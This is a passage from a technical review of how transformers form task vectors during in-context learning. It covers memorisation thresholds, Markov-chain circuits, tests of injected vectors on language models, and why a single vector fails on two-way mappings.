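With up to about 64 functions in training, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the list-based average. It did as well as possible on the training functions and poorly on new ones. With more functions, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To find where the behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more training sequences per function. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, this strengthened memorisation. Above it, the extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising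 the functions would have given a lower training error. In a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.

Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer above the threshold predicted new functions better than the list-based average, even when they blurred that average by whatever amount worked best on new functions. This makes it less likely that the model still looks up stored functions but remembers them so imprecisely that they blur into one another and cover the gaps. The threshold also only about doubled each time they doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the number of stored functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially. So these models can learn functions that are not on the list, in line with the regression experiments of Wang and colleagues. But the comparison covers only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the model ever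 puts the task into a single vector.

### A worked example with two chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for such a vector inside a two-layer transformer. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states, so a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities describes it completely. The researchers drew $K$ tables at random, kept them fixed, and trained the model to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states, each generated by one of the $K$ chains. The earlier states in a sequence serve as the demonstrations, and the current state is the query.

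Suppose training contained only two chains, equally often. From state A, one chain stays in A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, and otherwise they are identical. A new sequence has been in A ten times, staying 8 times and leaving twice. The probability of this record is $0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0043$ under the 0.9 chain and $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$ under the 0.5 chain, so the posterior probability of the 0.9 chain is

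$$\frac{0.0043}{0.0043 + 0.00098} \approx 0.82$$

A model that has memorised both chains should predict another stay with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.83. A model that ignores its training chains and just counts would predict 0.8, so the two models are hard to tell apart on a familiar chain.

Now take a sequence from a chain that was not in training, with 2 stays and 8 departures. The 0.5 chain explains this record about 120,000 times better than the 0.9 chain, so the memoriser predicts a stay with probability 0.5. The counter predicts 0.2. A longer sequence doesn't help the memoriser, whose prediction after 20 stays and 80 departures is still 0.5. (The ideal counter that Gibson and colleagues use adds one to every count, to avoid extreme predictions from short sequences. With two possible next states, that gives 0.25 after ten visits and 0.21 after a hundred.)

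Memorising still has an advantage on the training chains. With 128 chains, an ideal memoriser gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while an ideal counter needs around 10,000 to perform comparably. Training therefore favours memorisation for as long as the model is capable of it.

### Four phases of training

Gibson and colleagues trained models with 8 to 1,024 chains and compared them with four ideal predictors throughout training. The models nearly always behaved like one of the four, and each predictor defines a phase. Earlier work had found these phases, and Gibson and colleagues also described the circuits behind them.

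| Phase | What the model measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | how often each state occurs | from those frequencies, whatever the current state |
| M1 | how often each state occurs | identifies a training chain and uses its transition table |
| M2 | how often each state follows each other state | identifies a training chain and uses its transition table |
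| G2 | which states have followed the current one | from those frequencies |

Models began in G1 for almost every value of $K$. With few chains, they moved to M1 and then gradually to M2, and never learned to predict new chains well. With many chains, they moved abruptly from G1 to G2, where they predicted new chains as well as the ideal counter. With an intermediate number, they reached G2 but later drifted into M2 and lost the ability to predict new chains well.

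### What the pooled vector contains

The M2 circuit is the closest thing to a task vector whose every input and output the experimenters control. It works in four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position, so every position holds a pair such as "A, then C".
2. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
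4. The second MLP combines the average with the current state and outputs probabilities for the next one.

In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the first two steps, $\varphi_n$ is the average, $\psi$ is the second MLP and $\hat{\pi}_n$ is its prediction. The MLP in step 2 has to do something nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were just one vector for its first state plus another for its second, the sequences AABB and ABAB would have exactly the same average, although one stays in A and the other never does.

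Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, but it is the output of an attention layer, not a whole hidden state. In that respect it is more like the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, so calling it a "pooled vector" avoids confusion.

They found the circuit by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences, and keeping the connections whose replacement substantially changed the predictions. A model restricted to those connections kept much of its performance at $K = 32$. At 64 and 128 chains, it needed significantly more connections, so the four steps are a simplification in those cases.

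Several of their tests fit the idea that the pooled vector identifies a chain. As training went on, the vectors separated into clusters by chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one sequence's pooled vector with that of a sequence from another chain, the model applied the other chain's transition table to the original sequence's current state. This worked even with 64 and 128 chains. They also estimated that the vector's information about which chain was running rose towards $\log_2 K$ bits, the maximum for $K$ chains. For 64 chains that is 6 bits, while a full table has 90 independent probabilities.

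All of this would also happen if the vector contained the sequence's transition frequencies and the second MLP worked out the chain from them. To separate the two possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to read the chain's identity from the vector and another to read the transition frequencies. For comparison, they built vectors optimised for each purpose. They scaled each decoder's error so that 0 was the error on vectors optimised for its purpose and 1 was the error on vectors optimised for the other.

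The error for transition frequencies was above 1 at every setting Gibson and colleagues tried. The vectors were worse at conveying frequencies than vectors built only to identify chains. The error for identity was below 1 when the model was wide enough for the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector represents the posterior over chains. In the two-chain example, it would contain the 0.82 but not the 8 and the 2.

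A linear decoder can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the result for identity weakens as chains are added, but this is still the best evidence in any model for the lookup account. The vector identifies an entry, and the weights contain the transition tables. Those are literally tables of associations, so the strong form of the account holds here too.

### How the same model handles a new chain

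In G2, the model needs no summary of the chain. The first attention layer again copies the previous state into each position. The second attends to positions where the previous state matches the current one, and averages the states there. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the current state is A, and the states that followed A earlier are B, C and B, so the model gives B about twice the probability of C. Researchers first identified this circuit, called an induction head, in language models.

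The final position receives only a prediction of what follows the current state, A, and nothing about what follows B or C. Copying that prediction into a sequence whose current state is B should carry over the answer for A, so the injection would fail. This is an inference from the circuit, but it gives a case of a model that learns a new mapping from its context without forming a portable vector for it.

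### Why the number of chains decides between them

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. The first is at about $K_1^* = 94$ chains, where the model begins to reach G2. The change is sharp. With 94 chains and 64 random starts, some models formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps, and few fell in between.

They attribute this threshold to a race between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorisation takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit becomes useful first reduces the errors that would train the other. Changing the speed of either one moved the threshold, as their explanation implies. Slowing the induction head's training without altering the network roughly doubled $K_1^*$. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the true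 identity of the chain, raised it about tenfold.

Their theory of how the induction head forms is less well supported for the main model. In a simplified network with only eight adjustable numbers besides its position terms, they show that slight regularities in random chains, including a small tendency to return to the state before last, push the attention layers towards forming an induction head. The theory predicts that the time this takes grows with sequence length $N$ roughly as $N / \log N$. The prediction held in experiments with simple training methods but failed with rotary position encoding, which the main model uses. The evidence for the race comes mainly from changing the speeds, so it doesn't depend on this formula.

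Above the second threshold, $K_2^*$, the model should stay in G2 however long it trains. The experiments did not reach this threshold directly, so Gibson and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to how long G2 lasted before memorisation took over. The curve goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating the share of chains that the models memorised gives a second estimate of about 5,000.

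This second threshold seems to reflect capacity. In a minimal version of the M2 circuit, it rose roughly exponentially with the length of the pooled vector, as one might expect if the vector serves as a label. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the first MLP made almost no difference. So it is fairly easy to compute a vector that identifies one of many chains, but harder for the later layers to turn that vector back into a transition table.

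### A pooled vector can also carry a new chain

The same minimal circuit can't form an induction head, because it only averages. But it learned to predict new chains almost as well as the ideal counter when it was trained on very many chains and its pooled vector had at least about 100 numbers, as many as there are entries in the 10 × 10 table. Under these conditions, the second MLP reads the transition statistics from the vector. Gibson and colleagues got a similar result in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, which rules out an induction head.

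The lookup account is false for those models, because the vector carried a chain that was not in the weights, and the later layers applied it. The weak form of the account survives if the second MLP counts as a stored procedure for reading any table, but that reading makes it trivial.

Enough width did not by itself produce a vector that specifies a new task. When trained on few chains, the minimal circuit memorised them even when its vector could have held a whole table. The ordinary transformer had 64 numbers in its residual stream and attention that could search the sequence, and training it on many chains produced an induction head instead. Such a vector therefore seems to require varied training, enough width, and something that keeps the model from fetching the answer from the context.

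### Vectors for linear functions

Regression offers a further test, because a model cannot have memorised a linear function whose weights are newly drawn. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on linear functions of six numbers, with new weights for every prompt. They took the hidden state at the position of an example's output and inserted it at a placeholder token before a new input, with no examples in the prompt. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions made without any information about the task. The error was somewhat lower when the prompt included the examples.

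The vector might encode only which cluster a task's weights came from. There were six clusters, one centred on each input, so this alone would reduce the error a good deal, by an amount that depends on the spread within a cluster. Yang and colleagues state a variance of 1/4 for each weight, in which case knowing only the cluster would leave an error of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. That is worse than their baseline of 1.2, so the stated variance is inconsistent with the baseline. A standard deviation of 1/4 would reproduce the baseline almost exactly, and knowing only the cluster would then leave an error of 6 × 1/16, or about 0.38.

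The measured 0.25 is lower on either reading, so the vectors must have carried some information about the weights themselves. But if the smaller spread is correct, identifying the cluster could account for most of the improvement, from 1.2 to 0.38, and only the remaining drop to 0.25 would require finer information. The experiment shows that a vector can encode a continuous quantity that no list contains, though not very precisely.

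These vectors also appeared only when the prompt began with the placeholder and had no separate token between input and output. Yang and colleagues found no sign of them when the prompt had an arrow-like token there, as in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues. The vectors worked best in models with three to five layers. In some settings they were clearest after about four examples and then faded as the prompt grew longer, even though the model still performed the task when the examples were in the prompt.

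In eight-layer models, ordinary training produced vectors that were almost useless. Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for answering correctly from an injected vector. When they applied the term at a middle or late layer, the model was nearly as accurate with the vector as with the examples. The same was true for sine functions of a weighted sum, whose weights are also continuous. The added term did not reduce accuracy from the examples.

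The eight-layer models could thus have used a vector for unfamiliar functions, but ordinary training didn't lead them to. A failed injection may therefore reflect how the model was trained as well as the extraction method. The result also fits the condition from the Markov chains. Six weights fit easily into 64 numbers, and the models couldn't memorise the functions because every prompt used a new one. Yet they still spread the task over several layers when they had layers to spare.

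### A proof for retrieving a known concept

Mathematical work has so far gone furthest with the case in which a vector does retrieve something stored. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, start from a pattern in GPT-2: for tasks such as naming a country's capital, adding one fixed vector to the representation of the country lands close to that of the capital. Their mathematical model builds this pattern in. Each task $k$ has a direction $a_k$, and each word in it has a further component, $b_k$ or its opposite, at right angles to $a_k$. A query word and its answer are roughly

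$$x = 0.1\,a_k + b_k, \qquad y = a_k + b_k$$

If the task is naming national symbols, $x$ might be "China" and $y$ "panda". Adding $a_k$ to the query gives $1.1\,a_k + b_k$, whose nearest word is "panda". If the examples are about national flowers instead, the model has to add another task's direction to get "peony".

Bu and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer can learn this by gradient descent. The attention layer computes a vector from the examples, which the model normalises and adds to the query. After training on sentences that name the task, such as "the capital of Japan is Tokyo", this vector points approximately along $a_k$ and has almost no component in any other known direction. The error on lists of word pairs can then be made arbitrarily small if the lists are long enough and the noise is low. The model can compute the vector from the examples alone, and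 the same vector works for any query in the task.

Training on lists of word pairs, which is also the test format, gives a worse result. The vector then also contains components such as $b_k$ from the example words, which are unrelated to the query and can push the sum towards the wrong answer. The error stays constant, at about 20% in their simulation. Whether a model forms a clean task vector can therefore depend on the kind of text it was trained on, not just on how many tasks that text contains.

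The proof also shows that the trained model can handle words with entirely new components $b$, as long as the word and its answer share them. It covers a new task direction only if that direction is a mixture of known ones with non-negative weights. When a prompt mixes up to three known tasks, the retrieved vector becomes a weighted blend of their directions, much like a posterior over tasks.

This is a precise version of the lookup account, which Bu and colleagues restrict to certain factual questions with one-token answers. It can't explain antonyms, since Todd and colleagues showed that addition alone cannot produce them. It also doesn't test the lookup account against alternatives, because the proof assumes that "China" and "panda" share a component. The association is therefore in the word vectors before the model receives a prompt, and the proof shows that gradient descent can learn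 to use it.

### From toy tasks to language models

In the toy experiments, some transformers form vectors that index memorised tasks, while others with nearly the same architecture do not. To tell which kind a language model is, it would help to know where it lies relative to the thresholds. But as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. English-to-French translation could be one task or a separate task for every subject and style, and the count would change by orders of magnitude depending on the choice.

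The thresholds don't transfer either. Gibson and colleagues raised theirs from about 100 chains to about 1,000 by changing how fast one circuit learned. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold several times higher in a larger model than in a smaller one. The toy tasks were also equally common in training, whereas some tasks in ordinary text are millions of times more common than others. A language model might well have memorised common tasks such as antonyms and still have general methods for rarer kinds of pattern, so there may be no single answer for the whole model.

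Language models have more than enough width for a new mapping, so the more relevant obstacle is that attention can look up the pairs in the prompt. The induction head in the Markov-chain model did this.

Both mechanisms are known to be learnable, and that much does carry over to language models. A model that has both could behave as the lookup account predicts, with portable vectors only for familiar tasks. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet found a circuit in a large language model that builds and decodes a task vector as theirs does, so for now the comparison must rest on behaviour. Without a list of training tasks, researchers can still measure how well a language model already performs each task, and check whether its vectors work for the tasks it performs well and fail for the others.

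## Do extracted vectors work only for tasks the model can already do?

If an extracted vector only selects a stored mapping, it can't make a model do something the model had no way of doing before. Most published successes fit this prediction, but largely because researchers tested vectors on tasks their models could already do.

### How Todd and colleagues selected their tasks

Todd and colleagues screened for what the model could already do when they chose their tasks, extraction prompts and most of their test queries. They excluded tasks that a model couldn't do even with demonstrations, which left 18 tasks for finding the important attention heads in GPT-J. For example, GPT-J was no better than chance at picking the alphabetically first word in a list, and Llama 2 13B was no better than chance at capitalising the second letter of a word.

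These choices suited the study's aim of finding out how a model transmits a task it is performing. Removing the filter on queries barely changed the results, but that check covered the same familiar tasks, so we can't tell from it what a vector does for an unfamiliar one.

A model that succeeds with ten demonstrations may have learned the mapping in pretraining or from the prompt. The filters would have let through either kind, but the tasks were familiar, so the experiments didn't test mappings that the model could follow from demonstrations but hadn't learned beforehand.

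Function vectors didn't always work, even on tasks the model could already do. GPT-J could change a word's first letter to lower case and name an athlete's sport, but function vectors helped it little on either task.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests function vectors more broadly, on 40 tasks with 1,000 new queries each. Adding the vector to a prompt with shuffled labels restored most models to about the accuracy they had with intact prompts. The exception was Pythia 2.8B. The paper suggests this is because the model's attention heads are small, with 80 dimensions each compared with 128 in other models of similar size. If so, a vector can fail because of the model's architecture even if the weights contain the mapping.

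### Twelve tasks on six models

Nadaf more directly compared how well vectors work with how well the model can do the task. The 12 tasks ranged from antonyms and capitals to spelling words backwards, and the six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates in different styles, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". For every template, Nadaf extracted a mean-difference vector from prompts with five demonstrations and added it to the model's activations on 50 test prompts without demonstrations. The reported accuracy is the best across all layers and at least eight strengths.

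Before running the models, Nadaf predicted a range of accuracy for each task. All 12 averages were above their predicted ranges. The biggest surprises were two tasks involving individual letters, where Nadaf had expected the vectors to fail. Nadaf predicted at most 5% for writing a word in capitals, but the vectors scored 41–87% on the Llama and Gemma models. They did fail on Mistral, scoring 3–9%. The prediction for giving a word's first letter was at most 20%, but the vectors scored 36–78% across the six models. Spelling words backwards remained hard, at 3–39%.

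Accuracy varied most between models on the hypernym task, which is to name the category a thing belongs to ("sparrow → bird"). Vectors for this task scored 8.5% on base Llama and 90.2% on base Gemma. Nadaf concludes that the type of task predicts success only to the extent that it reflects what a particular model can do. As evidence, Nadaf reports that accuracy with the vector correlates with zero-shot accuracy across the 12 tasks (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). From this correlation, Nadaf argues that the vectors redirect abilities the models already have.

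A few of the results show how these measures relate:

| Task and model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms, Llama base | 4% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Hypernyms, Gemma base | 21% | 92% | 90.2% |
| Capital letters, Llama base | 7% | 86% | 41.3% |
| Capital letters, Mistral base | 1% | 8% | 3.0% |
| Country to capital, Llama base | 8% | 84% | 66.5% |
| First letter, Gemma tuned | 41% | 15% | 74.8% |

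Zero-shot accuracy predicts several of these results poorly. Base Llama did about equally badly without demonstrations on hypernyms, capital letters and capital cities, but its vectors worked well for cities, moderately for letters and hardly at all for hypernyms. In all six models in Nadaf's tables, vector accuracy correlates more strongly with accuracy given five demonstrations (0.82 to 0.94) than with zero-shot accuracy.

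### Other explanations for the correlation

Accuracy with the vector correlates with zero-shot accuracy partly because the vectors almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, so a task that started at 60% nearly always ended at 60% or more. The gain from the vector is a fairer measure, and in Nadaf's tables it correlates with zero-shot accuracy at only −0.25 to 0.36. This measure is biased the other way, since a task that starts at 60% has less room to improve. Still, zero-shot accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how much a vector will add.

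The correlation with five-shot accuracy is stronger, but that is expected whatever vectors contain, because a model that does a task badly from demonstrations should yield a poor vector. Base Llama got only 9% of hypernyms right with five demonstrations, so its hypernym vectors presumably came mostly from runs in which it was failing.

Another problem is that every template names the task or strongly hints at it. Given "The capital of France is", the model doesn't need a vector to tell which mapping to apply. Yet base Llama scored only 8% on capitals without demonstrations. An 8-billion-parameter model very likely knows these cities, so it may have continued with something like "one of the most visited cities in Europe". In that case, the demonstrations helped mainly by showing that a bare answer was wanted. The vector could have raised accuracy to 66.5% in the same way. If so, the template's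 wording selected the mapping, and the vector changed the form of the answer.

The scores also varied widely between templates for the same task and model. On base Llama, the vector for capital letters scored 0% with "{X} in uppercase is" and 90% with "The uppercase version of {X} is", where {X} stands for the query word. Scores for antonyms ranged from 10% to 92%. Each task's mapping is the same across templates, so these differences can't be explained by whether the weights contain it. Vectors from templates that worked well also tended to work on the other templates, which suggests that some wordings are poor sources of vectors. A researcher who tried only one template could have reported either that capitalising vectors fail or that they work very well.

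Choosing the best layer and strength separately for each template inflates the scores somewhat. Llama has 32 layers, so eight strengths give 256 combinations. If the model had a 5% chance of a correct answer under every combination, and the results were independent, the best combination would score about 15% on 50 prompts, enough to pass the 10% threshold that Nadaf uses for a working vector. The real results are not independent, since the prompts are the same and neighbouring layers behave alike, so the inflation is probably smaller. It matters for borderline cases, such as the vector for reversing the sentiment of a phrase, which scored 12.5% on base Gemma, but it can't account for scores of 90%.

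On the first-letter task, the vector gave higher accuracy than the five demonstrations in all six models. This isn't good evidence that the vectors created a new ability rather than redirecting an existing one, because of how answers were scored and because the best setting was chosen. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in the first three tokens of output, so a model that just repeated the word "banana" would have scored for "b". The vectors probably did more than cause repetition, since the tokens they favoured on base Llama were mostly single letters.

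None of the study's 12 tasks uses a mapping that the model would have to learn from the demonstrations. The results make it plausible that vectors work best where the model responds well to demonstrations, but they don't show what would happen with a newly learned mapping.

### Vectors that shift months

An experiment in a 2026 forum post comes closer, because its task has common and rare versions with the same form. Llama 3.2 3B had to move a given month forward by a fixed number of months, so that a shift of five turns March into August. People often write about the next month but seldom about the month seven months after October, so a model is less likely to have stored a separate mapping for each of the larger shifts.

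The experimenters used the function-vector method of Todd and colleagues to extract a vector for every shift from zero to eleven. They repeated this with six sets of months in the demonstrations. Some prompts drew on the whole year, while others used only a range such as September to December, with the same number of examples but more repetition.

All the vectors passed three common checks. First, the model could do the task from the demonstrations, including for months that had not appeared in them. Second, vectors extracted from two separate halves of the prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Third, injecting the vectors improved accuracy. Without a vector or demonstrations, the model repeated the month it was given, which is correct only for a shift of zero, so its overall accuracy was 8%. Even the worst set of vectors raised this to 26%.

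The experimenters then looked at which months the model produced. For shifts of two to ten, they took the share of answers that were correct and subtracted the share that were one month before or after the query. The resulting margin would be +1 if the model always applied the right shift and −1 if it always gave an adjacent month.

| Months in the demonstrations | Average distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, worst shift | Margin with the vector |
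|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the September–December vectors, the model gave an adjacent month about 95% of the time, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after. On the four months from the demonstrations, it gave an adjacent month every time. The vectors probably didn't carry the demonstrated pairs, since those pairs would have helped on these four months. The experimenters tried 672 combinations of vector, layer and strength to get the failed vectors to work, and none gave a positive margin.

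The rise to 26% hid this failure. If the vectors worked perfectly for shifts of zero, one and eleven and failed for all the others, the average over the 12 shifts would be 25%. The average alone can't distinguish that outcome from modest success on every shift.

Within this model and this family of tasks, better performance from the prompt did not mean better vectors, contrary to the trend across Nadaf's tasks. With the narrow set of demonstrations from January to June, the model got at least 83% right on every shift, but the vectors failed. The vectors partly worked when the demonstrations came from the whole year, even though the model got only 38% right on its worst shift.

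The failures fit the lookup account quite well. "Next month" and "previous month" are familiar operations, and the vectors may have selected a blend of the two. The prompted model must have got the size of the shift another way, perhaps by reading it from the demonstrations through attention. But a vector could also produce these answers without selecting the wrong mapping. All 12 shift vectors shared a component that made up 80–95% of each. If repetitive prompts weaken the small part specific to the shift, the vector might mean little more than "give a nearby month".

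The vectors extracted from all 12 months are harder to explain with the simplest lookup view. If the model had stored only the common shifts, it should not have given the correct month more often than an adjacent one for the middle shifts. A model that stores a general procedure for counting through the year could do this if the vector supplied the number of steps. The vector would still hold very little information, since choosing among 12 shifts takes only about 3.6 bits. But it would set a quantity inside a procedure, which is more than picking an entry from a list of finished mappings.

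I would not be fair to lean heavily on a margin of +0.35.

It could mean, for example, that half of the answers were correct and 15% were adjacent months. Most of the correct answers might come from fairly common shifts, such as two months. The result also depends on the extraction method. Vectors made by the method of Hendel and colleagues had negative margins for every set of months, including the full year. All of this evidence comes from one forum post about one small model and one family of tasks. The post announces a follow-up with a different family, which would show whether repetitive demonstrations weaken vectors more generally.

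### Which tasks fail in larger surveys

Measuring how often vectors fail when a model knows what to do takes more than twelve tasks, or twelve versions of one task. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested 3,096 tasks on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, and had larger models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each suitable instruction. The tasks include translating documents, classifying headlines, rewriting sentences and sorting lists.

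For each task, they applied the method of Hendel and colleagues ten times, with six demonstrations per prompt. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model gave each output two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether it was the right kind of answer and one for whether it was correct. A person independently scored 50 of the outputs, and these scores closely matched the model's.

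The vectors worked well on only a small subset of tasks. These tended to involve a single step, such as turning a statement into a question or a command. One vector made Llama translate a whole sentence into French, so long answers were not a problem in themselves. The clearest failures were on multi-step tasks that the models did well from demonstrations, such as sorting a list, labelling several items or matching things with their attributes. With demonstrations, Llama categorised "Banana, Pen, Shark" as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal, but with the vector it only listed the three words in different orders.

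A model that can label a banana as a fruit from a prompt has that association, so missing knowledge doesn't explain these failures. They are compatible with the lookup account, under which a vector needs a stored mapping but can still fail when there is one. But they are another reason not to conclude too much from a failure on an unfamiliar mapping, since vectors can fail on familiar ones too.

Tikhonov and colleagues also found that outputs consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. They suggest that the vector may give a model the instruction to choose a category but not the meaning of each category. That would fit the idea that a vector carries the general kind of task but loses the details given in the prompt. However, the two scores are only loosely comparable, because any classification label earns a high format score under the marking instructions, even if it is wrong.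 Most methods would therefore probably score higher on format than on correctness.

To find out why tasks with several steps fail, they built an artificial one. The input was a description of a car, and the output had to list its colour, city and model in a fixed structure. They first injected the usual vector once, at the arrow. They compared this with taking hidden states from the matching positions in a demonstration's output and injecting each one as the model reached that position. The figures below are average probabilities of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

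| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow made almost no difference. The later vectors helped a great deal, without making the model copy the demonstration's answer. In one case, injecting the hidden state from just before the word "green" in a demonstration made the model write "gray", the colour of the car in the new description. The vector seems to have conveyed that a colour should come next, leaving the model to find it in the text.

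The same method raised the probability of the field name "color" from zero to 0.81. This result is less informative because the field names were identical in every demonstration, so the vector could have contained the word itself. The comparison also favours the later vectors, since they supply fresh information when the model needs it. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that complex tasks depend on several vectors, one for each part. Their experiment supports this for one artificial task, and it remains a reasonable guess for the many others on which a single vector failed.

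Averages over a task can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on the broader class of vectors used to change a model's behaviour, and notes that a vector with a positive average effect often does nothing for some inputs and makes results worse on others. Nadaf found that vectors almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, but they could still have made results worse on some inputs. In the survey by Da Silva and colleagues, some models got worse even on average.

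Task vectors can also work poorly on tasks that don't require several steps. Dong and colleagues sorted short, familiar tasks into five groups. Task vectors reached between 62% and 85% accuracy on four of them, which covered factual knowledge, translation, grammar and simple operations on letters and lists. They reached only 42% on the fifth group, two-way mappings such as swapping upper and lower case.

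## Why does a single vector fail on mappings that run in both directions?

A prompt for a two-way mapping, such as swapping upper and lower case, mixes examples of both directions:

> a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

The right answer is "d". The model must be able to change case in both directions and identify which one the query requires. Dong and colleagues built such tasks because their theory implies that an injected vector should fail on them, however well the model can perform each direction.

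### A vector as one blended example

Dong and colleagues derive their conjecture, that a vector acts as one blended demonstration, for transformers with linear attention. Ordinary attention converts the similarity scores between tokens into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which makes the mathematics manageable. In every training prompt, a new matrix $W$ produced the outputs from the inputs, $y_i = W x_i$. Leaving out constant factors, the argument has three steps:

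1. With $n$ complete demonstrations in view, the best single attention layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x) = W'x, \qquad W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each term is one demonstration's output, weighted by the similarity between that demonstration's input and the query $x$. One step of gradient descent on the demonstrations, starting from zero, gives the same prediction.

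2. When the prompt has an arrow between each input and output, the first layer writes a blend of the demonstrations at the arrow, with input part $x_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output part $y_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. This is the task vector.

3. After injection into a prompt that contains only the query, the blend is the only demonstration the next layer can use. The sum in step 1 shrinks to one term, $W' = y_{tv}\, x_{tv}^\top$.

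A matrix of this form has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of $y_{tv}$. The matrix in step 1 can have rank up to $n$, because each demonstration can contribute its own output direction. Blending also pairs inputs with the wrong outputs. With two demonstrations of equal weight, $(y_1 + y_2)(x_1 + x_2)^\top$ contains the correct terms $y_1 x_1^\top$ and $y_2 x_2^\top$, but also the incorrect terms $y_1 x_2^\top$ and $y_2 x_1^\top$.

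### Why a rank-one matrix cannot swap two vectors

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Any rank-one matrix can be written as $W = p\,q^\top$, so it sends a vector $z$ to $(q \cdot z)\,p$, a multiple of $p$.

1. Since $y = Wx$, the vector $y$ is a multiple of $p$.
2. Since $x = Wy$, the vector $x$ is also a multiple of $p$. Both therefore lie on one line, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$.
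3. Then $x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = cy = c^2 x$. As $x$ is not zero, $c^2 = 1$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

Both cases are possible. The matrix $xx^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ sends $x$ to itself, and its negative sends $x$ to $-x$.

Two dimensions are enough to see what goes wrong. Let $x = (1, 0)$ stand for "a" and $y = (0, 1)$ for "A". One demonstration of a → A gives the matrix $yx^\top$, which sends "a" to "A" but sends "A" to zero. One demonstration in each direction gives the sum of two such matrices, which does the swap:

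$$yx^\top + xy^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now blend the two demonstrations first, with equal weights. The input part is $x + y = (1, 1)$ and so is the output part, which gives

$$(x + y)(x + y)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends both "a" and "A" to $(1, 1)$, an even mixture of the two, so the output gives the right letter but doesn't determine its case. Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model, where task vectors could produce the correct letter but couldn't distinguish upper case from lower.

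### The results on Llama 7B

They compared prompts containing ten demonstrations with task vectors, testing each direction alone and then both together. The figures are accuracies.

| Mapping | Prompt, each direction | Vector, each direction | Prompt, two-way | Vector, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
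| English and Italian | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and gerund | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present and past perfect | 0.82, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.78, 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
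| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Case swapping is the clearest result, since the model got every answer right with the prompt but little more than half right with the vector. The gerund row is nearly as clear. The French, past and past perfect rows are much weaker evidence about vectors, because the model also did poorly when given all ten demonstrations. It scored 0.52 on present and past, roughly what it would get by applying one direction to every query.

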